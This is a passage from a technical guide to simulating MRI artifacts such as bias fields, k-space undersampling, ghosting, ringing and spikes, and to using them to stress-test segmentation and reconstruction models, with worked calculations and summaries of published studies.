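The noise term comes after the field because MRI noise, which arises mainly from electrical resistance, does not fade where a coil picks up less signal. Suppose tissue has a brightness of 100 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, a signal-to-noise ratio of 20. If the coil's gain falls to 0.6, the tissue drops to 60 but the noise stays at 5, so the ratio falls to 12. A simulator that multiplies a finished scan by 0.6 also scales the noise, to 3, so the ratio stays at 20 and the dim regions are cleaner than real ones.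 Adding fresh noise with a standard deviation of 4 in those regions would bring the total back to 5. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) uses the same order to generate training images, applying the field first so that the noise level stays even across the image.

### Where the unevenness comes from

The receive coils cause part of the unevenness, in a pattern that depends on how the head is positioned among them. The coils affect the signal after the tissue has produced it, so a multiplier describes this part well.

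The rest comes from the transmit field, which is the field of the radio pulse. The angle by which the pulse tips the nuclei, called the flip angle, is proportional to its local strength. In a common type of rapid scan, the signal from a tissue is proportional to

sin α · (1 − E) / (1 − E · cos α), with E = e^(−TR/T1)

where α is the flip angle, TR is the repetition time and T1 is a time constant for how quickly the tissue recovers. T1 differs between tissues, so a weaker pulse changes their brightness by different amounts.

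With a TR of 20 milliseconds, an intended flip angle of 20°, and T1 values of 800 milliseconds for white matter and 1,400 for grey, white matter is 53% brighter than grey if the two contain equal amounts of water. Where the pulse is 30% too weak, the flip angle is only 14°. White matter then becomes 10% brighter and grey matter 20% brighter, because both recover more fully between weaker pulses. White matter is now only 41% brighter than grey. Reproducing this change would require a gain of 1.1 in white matter and 1.2 in grey matter, which no smooth multiplier can provide along the boundary between them.

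This matters most at 7 tesla, a field strength found mainly in research scanners. The radio pulse has a frequency of about 300 MHz and a wavelength of roughly 13 cm inside the head, shorter than the head, so waves from different sides reinforce each other in some places and partly cancel in others. At 1.5 tesla the wavelength is around half a metre and the pattern is much milder. Simulating the effect properly would require maps of each patient's T1 and water content, which an ordinary magnitude image does not contain. A model that performs well on images with multiplicative fields could still fail on 7 tesla scans.

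### Three ways to generate a field

The stable version of TorchIO uses a random polynomial:

B(x, y, z) = exp( Σ c_ijk · x^i · y^j · z^k ), over all i + j + k ≤ 3

The coordinates run from −1 to 1 along each axis of the volume. In three dimensions, 20 combinations of powers satisfy the condition: one constant, three linear, six quadratic and ten cubic terms. By default, the program draws each coefficient uniformly at random between −0.5 and 0.5. According to the documentation for TorchIO's *RandomBiasField*, the polynomial comes from a 1999 paper by Van Leemput and colleagues on classifying brain tissue, and the code comes from NiftyNet, an older library.

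If one linear coefficient is 0.5 and all the others are zero, the gain is e^(−0.5), or 0.61, at one side of the volume, 1 in the middle and 1.65 at the other side. The same tissue is then 2.7 times as bright on one side as on the other. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* puts typical unevenness at 10–20% across the image, and a linear coefficient of about 0.09 would give a 20% difference between the two sides. With all 20 terms active, the gain varies most at the corners, where it lies between 0.28 and 3.6 in roughly two fields out of three and is more extreme in the rest. The corners of a head scan contain only air, but in other scans the body can fill much more of the frame. A user reported on GitHub that NiftyNet's default coefficients might be too large.

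Several details of the code affect a stress test:

- The constant term multiplies the whole scan by a single number between 0.61 and 1.65. This changes the overall brightness without making it uneven.
- The coordinates span whatever array the program receives. If a developer crops a scan into small patches first, each patch gets a complete field, which is far steeper than a real one.
- The program draws a separate field for each image of a patient, although the coils shade all the images from one session in much the same way if the head stays still.

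Multiplying every coefficient of the polynomial by a factor s turns the field B into B^s. A developer can therefore draw one set of coefficients and raise s in steps, which increases the severity while the bright and dark regions stay in place.

*VHU-Net* (2025), a study of bias-field correction in body scans, used TorchIO's generator with the default range and compared its fields with ones built from Legendre polynomials, another standard choice. It describes TorchIO's fields as more uneven locally and closer to those in clinical scans. But Legendre polynomials and the plain powers TorchIO uses can produce exactly the same polynomials at any given degree, so the difference must come from the degree, the range of the coefficients or the exponential.

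Wang and colleagues built their field from Gaussian bumps instead, to imitate coils close to the head. Their program picks five random points near the edge of the brain and places a smooth, bell-shaped bump with a standard deviation of 75 pixels, about 75 mm, at each. Such a field can be written as

B(x) = m + (M − m) · g(x)

where g is the combined height of the bumps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and M and m are the highest and lowest gains. By default these are 1.25 and 0.75. With a single bump, the gain would be 1.25 at its centre, 1.05 at a distance of 75 mm and 0.82 at 150 mm. Wang and colleagues tested limits from 1.05 and 0.95 up to 1.4 and 0.6, and the harshest setting clearly lowered the Dice score of their tumour model. They fixed the random draw for each patient, so the bumps stayed in place as the severity rose. The developer sets the gain limits directly here, which makes the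 severity easier to read than a polynomial coefficient.

A simple paraboloid is the third option. Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, used it to test five pretrained models, and its effect on them grew more steadily with severity than that of the other image-domain corruptions. The formula is

B = 1 − λ · (dx²/W² + dy²/H² + dz²/D²)

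where dx, dy and dz are distances from the centre of the volume, W, H and D are its dimensions, and λ sets the severity. The gain is 1 at the centre. At a corner, each distance is half the corresponding dimension, so the bracket equals 3 × 0.25 and the gain is 1 − 0.75λ. Mielcarz and colleagues used five values of λ from 0.6 to 1.4, which give corner gains of 0.55, 0.40, 0.25, 0.10 and −0.05.

A negative gain has no physical meaning, and it appears when λ exceeds 4/3. The damage here was small because only a sliver at each corner had a negative gain, and the program then clipped all values to between 0 and 1. The same formula could erase tissue in a scan that fills the frame. Without clipping, the negative values could break any later step that takes a logarithm. Linear ramps have a similar limit. In *Realistic Image Normalization for Multi-Domain Segmentation*, a slope of 1 takes the gain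 from 0 at one edge to 2 at the other, which blanks out the first edge. It is sensible to compute the lowest and highest gain inside the body before each test and report them as the severity.

| Generator | Setting | Range of gains | Brightest region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | One linear term of 0.5 | 0.61 to 1.65 | One side |
| Gaussian bumps | Default | 0.75 to 1.25 | Near the edge of the brain |
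| Gaussian bumps | Harshest tested | 0.6 to 1.4 | Near the edge of the brain |
| Paraboloid | λ = 0.6 | 0.55 to 1 | Centre |
| Paraboloid | λ = 1.4 | −0.05 to 1 | Centre |

The shapes also differ. Gaussian bumps resemble the pattern of receive coils, while the paraboloid's bright centre is more typical of the transmit field at high field strengths. The paraboloid never exceeds 1, so it lowers the scan's overall brightness as well as making it uneven. Its average over the volume is 1 − 0.25λ, which falls from 0.85 to 0.65 over the range that Mielcarz and colleagues tested, so part of any drop in a model's performance could come from the overall darkening.

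Version 2 of TorchIO, the development version with the redesigned motion transform, also has a new bias-field generator. Its *BiasField* transform fills a coarse grid with random values from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, enlarges the grid to the size of the image by linear interpolation, and takes the exponential. For a volume 256 voxels wide, the grid has about six points along each axis, so the gain can change from 0.61 to 1.65 within about 50 voxels. A cubic polynomial is usually smoother, since it changes direction at most twice along any line. The number 0.5 used to be the largest possible coefficient and is now a standard deviation, which about a third of the grid values exceed in magnitude. According to TorchIO's *Migrating from v1 to v2*, this transform still produces a random field when the developer gives no settings, whereas some others, such as rotation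 and scaling, now leave the image unchanged.

### Searching for the worst field

A random generator shows how a model behaves under a typical field. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, searched for the field that disturbs a particular model the most. This is an adversarial method, meaning that it uses the model's own weaknesses to choose the input. In symbols, it looks for

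max over c of D[ f(I), f(I · B(c)) ], with |B(c) − 1| ≤ 0.3 everywhere

Here I is the image, f is the segmentation model, c is the set of control points that determine the field, and D measures the difference between two outputs, combining the differences in the model's probabilities and in its outlines. The control points are logarithmic gains on a 4 × 4 grid. The program joins them into a smooth surface with B-splines (curves made from short polynomial pieces), then takes the exponential to get the gains. The limit keeps every gain between 0.7 and 1.3.

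The search starts from random control points. The program computes the gradient of D, which gives the direction in which a small change to the 16 values would alter the model's output fastest, and takes a step in that direction. If the field then exceeds the limit, the program shrinks it. This is a form of projected gradient ascent and can be repeated, but Chen and colleagues found that one step was enough for their purpose.

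An approximate calculation shows why the search finds worse fields than random sampling. If the output changes in proportion to a small change in the control points, a step in a random direction has on average only about 1/√16, or a quarter, of the effect of an equally long step in the worst direction. Drawing more random fields reduces this difference slowly.

Chen and colleagues used the method to train models, with a second stage that adjusts the model so that the adversarial field disturbs it less. They used heart scans from 100 patients in a public collection and computed Dice scores for the heart muscle. In one experiment, the model trained only on healthy hearts and was tested on healthy and diseased ones. In another, it had a single labelled patient to train on.

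| Training method | Dice, trained on healthy hearts | Dice, one labelled patient |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 0.841 | 0.560 |
| Plus adversarial pixel noise | 0.853 | 0.570 |
| Plus random bias fields | 0.852 | not reported |
| Plus adversarial bias fields | 0.868 | 0.650 |

The gain over random fields was 0.016 on 84 test patients, which is modest even if it holds up on other data. With three labelled patients, adversarial fields raised the score from 0.796 to 0.826, a much smaller gain than with one. Chen and colleagues had also removed existing bias fields from all the images beforehand, so the improvement probably reflects better generalisation to unfamiliar hearts more than resistance to shading. The result does not show how much a worst-case field harms a trained model.

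For a stress test, a developer can keep the model fixed and run only the search. One step may be too few, because a weak search makes a model look robust, so several steps from several random starting points are safer. The search maximises the change in the model's output, which does not always increase the error. If the model was wrong on the clean scan, the field might push it towards the right answer. The developer should therefore compute the Dice score against the expert's outline, or use that outline in the search itself.

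A failure under an adversarial field proves that a harmful field exists within the gain limit, but not how often a scanner would produce one. Testing on randomly drawn realistic fields can estimate that frequency, but may miss rare failures. It makes sense to run both tests with the same gain limit so that the results are comparable.

A follow-up from the same group, *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021), extended the search to chains of alterations. Its program, AdvChain, picks at random from noise, a bias field, a shift or rotation of the whole image, and a smooth deformation of the anatomy, applies them in random order, and optimises all their settings together. If an alteration changes the position of the anatomy, AdvChain reverses that change in the model's output before comparing it with the output for the original image. Chains can expose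 failures that no single artifact would reveal, but the developer then has to remove the alterations one at a time to find the cause.

### Correction and normalisation before the model

Many pipelines try to remove the bias field before a scan reaches the model. The most common tool is N4, which Tustison, Avants and colleagues published in 2010 as an improved version of the older N3 algorithm. It relies on the way a smooth field blurs the histogram of brightness values. Each tissue forms a fairly narrow peak in an even scan, but a field widens the peak by making the same tissue bright in one place and dim in another. N4 takes the logarithm of the image, sharpens its histogram, and compares each voxel with its sharpened value. The differences give a rough estimate of the field, which N4 smooths with B-splines. It repeats the process until the estimate settles, then divides the image by the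 estimated field.

The simulators described here make the same assumption as N4, that the field is smooth and multiplicative, and Chen and colleagues modelled their fields on N4's. If a developer corrupts a scan and then runs N4, the correction is therefore unusually easy and may remove most of the artifact. The model would then score nearly as well as on the clean scan, even if it were very sensitive to shading. Real fields are harder to correct. N4 cannot restore contrast that an uneven transmit field has changed, and dividing by a low gain amplifies the noise in dim regions. N4 can also misidentify a large, diffuse lesion as part of the field.

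Intensity normalisation, which puts all scans on a common brightness scale, can hide or worsen the effect of the bias field. Dividing by the average brightness cancels the constant term in TorchIO's polynomial but leaves the shading. Dividing by the maximum can worsen the effect by changing the values of tissue that the field left alone. For example, if the brightest tissue in a scan has a value of 100 and a structure in the centre has a value of 60, dividing by the maximum maps the structure to 0.6. If the field multiplies the brightest tissue by 1.65 and leaves the centre unchanged, the maximum becomes 165 and the structure's normalised value falls to 0.36, a drop of about 40%.

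The developer must choose where in the pipeline to apply the field. Corrupting the scan before all preprocessing tests the whole system as a hospital would run it. Wang and colleagues did this, and they advise developers of tumour models not to neglect bias correction. Corrupting after N4 but before normalisation imitates a field that N4 failed to remove, or a pipeline that skips N4. Corrupting after normalisation tests the network alone, but may give it values that it would never receive in use. If the program also clips values to between 0 and 1, a gain of 1.4 sets tissue at 0.8 and tissue at 0.9 to the same maximum value.

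Mielcarz and colleagues applied the field at a point in between, after a normalisation common to all five models and before each model's own preprocessing. All the models therefore started from identical corrupted images, but the results reflect each model together with its preprocessing. A model could look robust because its preprocessing cancelled part of the field.

If the pipeline includes N4, the most informative test is to apply the same field before N4 in one run and after it in another, and report both results. The clean scans need the same preprocessing as the corrupted ones, or the comparison will mix the effect of the field with the effect of N4. Dividing the corrupted scan by the clean one at each voxel, right after N4, shows how much of the field is left. If the ratio is nearly constant across the head, N4 has removed the field and the model has received almost the same image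 twice.

The clean scan often has its own bias field, which multiplies with the simulated one. If the coils made the left side of the head 20% too bright and the simulated gain there is 0.83, the left side becomes correct, and the "corrupted" scan is more even than the original. At low severity, such cases could make a model seem to improve. Chen and colleagues avoided this by running N4 on every image first, so the field they added was nearly the only one present.

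## Simulating undersampling, ghosting, ringing and spikes

A bias field can be added without computing k-space, but the remaining artifacts require it. Undersampling deletes lines of k-space, periodic ghosting weakens some lines, ringing comes from cutting off the outer lines, and a spike is a single badly wrong value. The simulator transforms the clean image into pseudo k-space, changes some of the values and transforms the result back. The expert's outline remains valid, as it does with a bias field.

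### Missing lines

Suppose a program keeps every R-th line of k-space, including the central one, and sets the rest to zero. This comb-shaped mask equals a sum of R waves:

M(k) = (1/R) · Σ e^(2πi·k·m/R), for m = 0, 1, …, R − 1

On a line that is a multiple of R, every term equals 1 and the mask is 1. On any other line the terms cancel. By the shift theorem, multiplying k-space by one of these waves shifts the image by m·N/R pixels, where N is the number of lines, so the result is

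image(y) = (1/R) · Σ ρ(y − m·N/R)

Keeping every fourth line of 256 (R = 4) gives four copies of the anatomy, 64 pixels apart, each at a quarter of its true strength. Any part of a copy that runs off one edge of the image reappears at the opposite edge. If the head is 160 pixels wide, each pixel sums signal from two or three places in it. Parallel imaging separates these overlaps when several coils are available.

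The artifact also depends on the comb's position. If the comb starts one line off centre, the four copies keep their strength but their phases differ by 90° steps, so they partly cancel where they overlap. The deleted lines then include the central one, so the picture loses its overall brightness. If the program picks the starting line at random, the artifact will therefore vary between runs at the same R.

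Most undersampling masks also keep a block of central lines. The broad waves then come through intact and only the finer detail folds over, so the extra copies look like outlines of the anatomy. Keeping these lines lowers the acceleration. In their extension of TorchIO, Wu and colleagues kept every second line plus all of the central 24. On a 256-line grid that makes 140 lines, a speed-up of 1.8 instead of 2.

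Random undersampling gives a different kind of error. If the program keeps each line with probability p, the image contains the true anatomy at strength p plus an error that spreads along the phase-encoding direction. For each column of pixels in that direction, the typical size of the error is

√(p·(1 − p)) × the root-mean-square brightness of the column

For p = 1/4 this comes to 43% of the column's brightness, which would hide the anatomy. Nearly all of this error comes from losing central lines. If the mask always keeps them and they hold 99% of the signal energy, the error falls to about 4%. The remaining error contains no distinct copies of the image and looks much like noise. In a 2D scan it forms streaks, because the mask is random along only one axis. In a 3D scan, a mask that is random in both phase-encoding directions spreads the error more evenly.

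Noise-like errors suit compressed sensing, a family of reconstruction methods that assume the image has a compact description, such as a few wavelets. These errors have no such description, so the software can suppress them while keeping the anatomy. Folded copies of a head are as compact as the head itself, so they are much harder to remove.

Shaw, Sudre and colleagues (2021), in *A Decoupled Uncertainty Model for MRI Segmentation Quality Estimation*, used both kinds of mask to train a model that outlines grey matter and estimates its own uncertainty. They describe the result as wraparound, which occurs when the scanned field is smaller than the body. This happens here because spacing the lines four times as far apart shrinks the field of view fourfold. A real scanner would store only this smaller field, 64 pixels wide, but the simulator fills the original 256 pixels with copies of it.

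### Ringing

If a program keeps only the central c lines, nothing folds over. Cutting off the edges of k-space amounts to smearing the image with the function

h(y) = sin(π·c·y/N) / (N · sin(π·y/N))

which has a tall central peak and ripples on both sides. The peak blurs fine detail, and the ripples appear beside sharp boundaries as Gibbs ringing. Next to an edge, the brightness overshoots by about 9% of the edge's height. Keeping more lines makes the ripples narrower but doesn't make the first one lower. With 128 of 256 lines, it peaks about 2 pixels from the edge, and the next ones follow at intervals of 4 pixels.

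Mielcarz and colleagues kept between 169 and 107 lines along a 240-voxel axis, which makes the smallest visible detail 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide. Shaw and colleagues undersampled k-space much more heavily, by factors of 2 to 12. At a factor of 12, a 256-line axis keeps only about 21 lines.

The effect of a cutoff also depends on whether the scanner zero-padded the clean image. If a 256-line image was reconstructed from 128 measured lines, keeping the central 169 removes no measured data, and the "corrupted" image will look almost the same as the original.

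### Periodic ghosting

A ghosting simulator weakens the lines of the comb without deleting them. If it multiplies every R-th line by a factor α, the mask is 1 − (1 − α)·M(k), and the image becomes

(1 − (1 − α)/R) · ρ(y) − ((1 − α)/R) · (the other R − 1 copies)

Mielcarz and colleagues used R = 3 and lowered α from 0.70 to 0.45. At α = 0.45, the strongest setting, (1 − α)/R is 0.55/3, or about 0.18. The main image has 0.82 of its original strength, and two ghosts appear with 0.18 of that strength, one shifted 80 voxels in each direction along a 240-voxel axis.

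The ghosts have a negative sign, so they darken tissue where they overlap it and brighten the air, because the final magnitude step removes the sign. Suppose a uniform head of brightness 1 fills voxels 50 to 190 of that axis:

| Voxels | What lies there | Brightness after ghosting |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | Air and two ghosts | 0.37 |
| 30–50 | Air and one ghost | 0.18 |
| 50–110 | Head and one ghost | 0.63 |
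| 110–130 | Head alone | 0.82 |

The other half of the axis mirrors this one, so the artifact leaves a bright strip down the middle of the head with darker tissue on both sides, and adds head-shaped signal where there should be none. In the segmentation test by Mielcarz and colleagues, ghosting changed the model's output more than any other corruption. Part of that effect may come from the overall darkening, since the program also weakens the central line.

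TorchIO's version protects the centre. The documentation for TorchIO's *RandomGhosting* lists a number of ghosts n, by default between 4 and 10, and an intensity s between 0.5 and 1. The code multiplies every n-th plane of k-space by 1 − s, restores the central plane, and keeps the real part of the result. The main image therefore has strength 1 − s/n and each ghost has strength s/n. Several consequences are easy to miss:

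- Asking for n ghosts gives n − 1 ghosts and the original.
- More ghosts means fainter ones. With n = 4 and s = 1, three ghosts have a strength of 0.25 each. With n = 10 and s = 0.5, nine ghosts have a strength of 0.05.
- The documentation describes the intensity as relative to the maximum of k-space, but in TorchIO's code it is the fraction removed from each chosen plane.
- If the developer passes a single number, such as 10, the program draws n from 0 to 10. A draw of 0 leaves the scan untouched. A draw of 1 weakens every plane except the central one, and at full intensity this erases all structure along that axis.
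- The size of the image can change the number of ghosts. With n = 4 on a 256-voxel axis, the comb passes through the centre and gives three ghosts. On a 182-voxel axis it misses the centre by one plane. Keeping the real part then averages the mask with its mirror image, which leaves a single ghost halfway across the picture.

None of this simulates a moving body. Imagine that the head really did shift slightly during every third line. Those lines would hold the k-space of the shifted head, and the image would be

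ρ + (1/3) · Σ (ρ_shifted − ρ), displaced by 0, 80 and 160 voxels

The ghosts contain only the difference between the two positions, which is close to zero inside uniform tissue and large at its borders, so a small movement produces ghosts made of outlines. Weakening a comb of k-space lines instead copies the whole head, including flat regions. TorchIO's documentation lists pulsing blood, the heartbeat and breathing as the main causes of ghosts in patients. In those cases only the moving part, such as an artery or the chest wall, repeats across the image. Mielcarz and colleagues call their version periodic k-space ghosting because it includes no movement over time. This kind of simulation is a reasonable test of how a model handles displaced copies, but a poor guide to how it handles patient movement.

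### Spikes

If electrical interference adds an error a to a single k-space value, the inverse transform adds a wave of amplitude a/V to the image, where V is the number of voxels. An error 16 lines from the centre of a 256-line axis produces stripes 16 pixels apart across the whole image.

In a magnitude image, the stripes from a single spike appear over tissue, where the wave alternately adds to the signal and subtracts from it. Air gives no signal, and a lone wave has the same magnitude everywhere, so the background turns an even grey. Two spikes interfere with each other and produce a pattern over air as well. Mielcarz and colleagues always added two spikes, at random places, and varied only their height.

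Like Shaw and colleagues, they set the height of a spike relative to the largest value in k-space. For a magnitude image, this is the central value, which equals the sum of all the voxels. A spike of α times the maximum therefore adds a wave whose height is α times the image's average brightness. If two-thirds of the volume is air and the tissue averages 0.45, the overall average is 0.15, and an α of 1 produces stripes of height 0.15. Cropping out the air first would triple the height of the stripes at the same α.

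| Fault | Mielcarz and colleagues, mildest to strongest | Shaw and colleagues, range for training |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosting | Every third line × 0.70 to × 0.45 | Only through simulated motion |
| Lost outer lines | Resolution lower by 1.4 to 2.2 times | 2 to 12 times |
| Spikes | Two, each 0.45 to 1.05 times the maximum | 1 to 10 times the maximum |
| Missing lines | Not tested | Random or regular gaps |

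The two groups chose their ranges for different purposes, and the mildest training artifacts are roughly as severe as the harshest test artifacts. Mielcarz and colleagues chose theirs by eye to keep the anatomy recognisable, and they warn that the levels do not correspond to clinical grades of image quality.

Both programs treat the volume as a single 3D k-space, so one spike puts stripes through every slice. In a 2D scan, a brief burst of interference would spoil only the slice the scanner was recording at that moment.

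### Testing a model that receives the finished image

Undersampling can test either a downstream model, such as a segmentation network, that receives an already reconstructed image, or the reconstruction network itself, which fills in the missing data.

The simplest simulation sets the missing k-space lines to zero and gives the model the folded image. This is harsher than most hospital images, because the scanner's software normally fills the gaps during reconstruction. The remaining errors are amplified noise, smoothed detail or, with a learned reconstruction, structure that looks plausible but is wrong. A more realistic test undersamples the data and reconstructs it with the kind of software the hospital uses before running the model.

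Rotkopf, Schlimbach and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of breast lesion segmentation under MRI undersampling*, tested simple undersampling on breast scans with raw k-space from fastMRI, New York University's public collection. They trained a U-Net, a widely used type of image network, with random undersampling as one of the training augmentations, and tested it on 63 examinations with confirmed cancer. Its mean Dice score was 0.52 on complete data, 0.45 with a quarter of the data and 0.07 with a sixteenth (sixteenfold acceleration). It missed the lesion entirely in 73% of patients at sixteenfold acceleration and in all of them at 32-fold.

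They also built a hybrid network that processes the k-space data, applies an inverse Fourier transform and then outlines the lesion. It did no better than the ordinary U-Net on complete data, with a Dice score of 0.51, but it still scored 0.23 at sixteenfold acceleration. The measurements therefore still contained some information about the lesion that the ordinary U-Net could not recover from the folded image. The hybrid needed about nine times the computation, and a Dice score of 0.23 is far too low for clinical use.

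Better image quality does not guarantee better results from a downstream model. *K2S*, a public challenge on knee scans, asked teams to segment undersampled data, and the third-placed entry skipped reconstruction, according to *Understanding Benefits and Pitfalls of Current Methods* (2025). That paper leaves open whether good segmentation needs a high-quality reconstruction. *Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods* (2025) tested a simpler task, deciding whether a known signal is present somewhere in a simulated image, at accelerations up to twelvefold. A U-Net reconstruction greatly improved the usual image-quality scores compared with a basic coil combination, but did not improve detection at any acceleration. Tests of a downstream model should mainly report its error on the task, with image quality as a secondary result.

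### Testing a reconstruction network

A reconstruction network is harder to test because it can fail by inventing things. The best-known early test comes from Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, which appeared in a journal in 2020. They took six published networks, four for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT), and ran three checks on them:

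1. Search for a tiny change r to the image that alters the output as much as possible. If A is the undersampled Fourier transform, y the measured data and f the network, the search looks for a small r that makes f(y + A·r) − f(y) large.
2. Add small, clearly visible details to the image, such as card symbols or letters, and look for them in the reconstruction.
3. Give the network more k-space lines than it had in training.

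Compressed sensing, run on the same data, served as a control to check that a failure came from the network and not from the problem being unsolvable.

| MRI network | Share of k-space | Tiny changes | Added symbols | More lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | 60% | Severe errors | Preserved | Cannot accept them |
| DAGAN | 20% | No failure shown | Badly blurred | Worse images |
| Deep MRI | 33% | Severe errors | Preserved | Better images |
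| MRI-VN | 15% | Severe errors | Somewhat blurred | No improvement |

The last column is the most surprising and bears directly on simulated undersampling. A radiographer who chooses a slower scan to get a cleaner image could end up with a worse one. Both CT networks also performed worse when given more data.

Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning typically gives unstable reconstruction methods, whereas the tiny changes barely affected compressed sensing. But they had designed those changes to disrupt the networks. In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) searched for damaging changes separately for each method. They compared two trained networks (a U-Net and VarNet, then the leading design), a network that needs no training data, and compressed sensing, all at fourfold acceleration on fastMRI. On ten knee images,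 every method was vulnerable to the changes designed for it, and the changes designed for compressed sensing had only a mild effect on the U-Net. They do not rank the methods by this test, because the search may have found the worst case for one and missed it for another.

They also tested changes a hospital is more likely to meet. They moved from fastMRI to 18 knee scans from Stanford, between knees and brains in both directions, and from ordinary images to the hundred that a fifth method had reconstructed worst. All four methods lost a similar amount of quality each time, so the ranking hardly changed. Even compressed sensing suffered, because one of its settings must be tuned on a particular dataset. On 22 knee images with marked injuries, VarNet reproduced the small features best and compressed sensing worst.

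The two studies are less opposed than they look, because a network can beat the older methods on average, even under realistic changes, and still fail badly on some inputs. Methods with similar average drops in performance can also make different kinds of errors. Darestani and colleagues found that networks trained on knees sometimes left fold-over artifacts in brain images, and that VarNet handled the Stanford scans only after they adjusted the data's resolution by hand.

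Work from 2025 and 2026 examines more specific failures. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, searched for a small change to the k-space data that makes a pretrained network draw a short white line in the middle of the image without altering the rest. On brain scans, the inputs before and after the change were practically identical, with a structural similarity (SSIM, a measure of visual likeness that equals 1 for identical images) of 1.00. The U-Net's reconstructions had a mean SSIM of only 0.68. VarNet's averaged 0.98, normally an excellent score, even though the change was designed to insert a false structure. The usual quality scores could not reliably separate images with false structures from sound ones.

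Buğday and colleagues infer that such errors could easily arise from noise alone, but their evidence does not establish this. The program took 150 steps towards a line chosen in advance and, like the search for the worst bias field, gives no estimate of how often such a change would arise by chance.

Changing the sampling mask is a more realistic test. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) describes one at sixfold acceleration. The training mask had a fully sampled centre covering 5.3% of the lines, and masks with a 3% or 16% centre both gave larger reconstruction errors. The 16% mask is extreme because the scanner records only 16.7% of the lines in total at sixfold acceleration. That leaves almost none for the rest of k-space, so the network has to infer nearly all the fine detail.

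Variety in training appears to make networks more robust. *Towards a Unified Theoretical Framework for Splitting-based Self-Supervised MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reports that randomly varying the masks and the acceleration during training made a network more robust to different sampling at test time, in tests at 8-fold and 12-fold acceleration. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) compared fixed masks with masks optimised together with the network, and the optimised masks performed significantly better on unfamiliar kinds of scan. According to *MosaicMRI*, Lin and Heckel found that a network trained on a mixture of scanners, body parts, contrasts and field strengths was at least as robust as one trained on any single source.

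A simulator that starts from a magnitude image cannot reproduce some failures, because it has no separate coil signals. Many leading networks estimate the sensitivity of each coil, then use that estimate at every later step. *UEPS* (2026) found that the estimates become less reliable on unfamiliar scans and that the errors can carry through to the final image. Its alternative, which reconstructs each coil's image separately, performed about as well on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data.

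### The trap in already processed images

Undersampling pseudo k-space can also make a reconstruction method look much better than it is. In *Implicit data crimes* (2022), the journal version of *Subtle Data Crimes*, Shimron, Tamir and colleagues traced the problem to the processing done before images reach a public database.

Zero-padding is the clearest example. If the scanner doubles the image size along both axes, the measured data occupy only the central quarter of the new k-space. Most random masks sample the centre more densely than the edges, so a mask with a nominal sixfold acceleration keeps 17% of all the points but a much larger share of the measured data. Shimron and colleagues found that this share was 24% with a mask that mildly favours the centre and 38% with one that strongly favours it. The true accelerations were therefore 4.1 and 2.6.

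This explains the 26% to 42% drop in measured error that they found for twofold padding. The drop was about the same for a neural network, for compressed sensing and for a method that learns small image patches. Comparison with the reference image cannot reveal the problem, because that image has gone through the same processing.

JPEG compression has a similar effect because it discards detail that is hard to compress, which is also the detail that reconstruction methods handle worst. With heavy compression, the measured error fell by 15% to 67%, depending on the method and the acceleration. In one example at the default compression level, the error was 30% lower although the reconstructions looked alike. The paper's abstract gives the largest artificial improvement as 48%, which is lower than the largest figure in its results.

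The gain disappeared when Shimron and colleagues trained networks on zero-padded images and ran them on unpadded data. Performance dropped by up to 47%, and small details in the meniscus, a cartilage in the knee, became blurred. The experiments used magnitude images from a single simulated coil, and the main test set had 122 slices from seven people, so the exact percentages may differ on other data.

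Discarding the phase makes the problem easier still, because each measured point then also determines the value of its mirror image across the centre. If a mask keeps a random quarter of the points, the chance that it includes a given point or its mirror image is 1 − 0.75², or 44%, so a nominal fourfold acceleration is effectively about 2.3-fold.

Data labelled as raw k-space may also have been processed. *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes* (2025) describes public datasets in which parallel imaging had filled in the skipped lines before release. These data look fully sampled, but a method tested on them has to recover values that software computed from neighbouring lines. The synthesised lines appear as stripes in a plot of the log k-space magnitude, so it is worth plotting a few examples first. For padded images, Shimron and colleagues advise looking for the border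 around the measured data, cropping it off and reporting every processing step.

It is less clear how much the trap distorts tests of segmentation models. Rotkopf and colleagues ran their breast-lesion experiment on acquired k-space, on synthetic k-space made from the same group's reconstructed images, and on synthetic k-space from MAMA-MIA, a separate collection of 1,506 cases. The ordinary U-Net scored as follows:

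| Source of the k-space | Dice, complete data | Dice, 4-fold | Dice, 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired by the scanner | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Synthetic, same dataset | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic, MAMA-MIA | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

The U-Net collapsed just as badly on synthetic data from the original dataset (middle row), so synthetic k-space does not necessarily hide most of the damage from undersampling, as the first and last rows alone would suggest. The difference between those two rows probably comes from the datasets, and MAMA-MIA is larger and more varied. Rotkopf and colleagues nevertheless see their comparison as extending the concern about synthetic k-space to segmentation. The control does not isolate the padding and compression that caused the bias in the reconstruction experiments, so a developer working with archived images still has to check for both.

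## Running a stress test on a model

Besides the simulator, a stress test's score depends on which artifacts are applied, where they enter the pipeline, the severity steps and the random draws. A careless choice in any of these can lower the score for reasons that have little to do with the model.

Wang and colleagues, the Michigan group that built bias fields from Gaussian bumps, give the fullest worked example. They tested a U-Net that outlines gliomas, a family of brain tumours. It was trained on 103 patients with glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind, and 66 with low-grade glioma, all from the 2018 edition of BraTS, a public brain tumour segmentation competition. The test set held another 34 patients with glioblastoma and 44 with low-grade glioma. For each patient, the network takes four scans made with different settings: T1-weighted, T1-weighted after an injection of contrast agent,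 T2-weighted, and FLAIR, which suppresses the signal from free fluid so that the swelling around a tumour stands out. It returns one outline of the whole tumour, including the swelling.

### Choosing the artifacts

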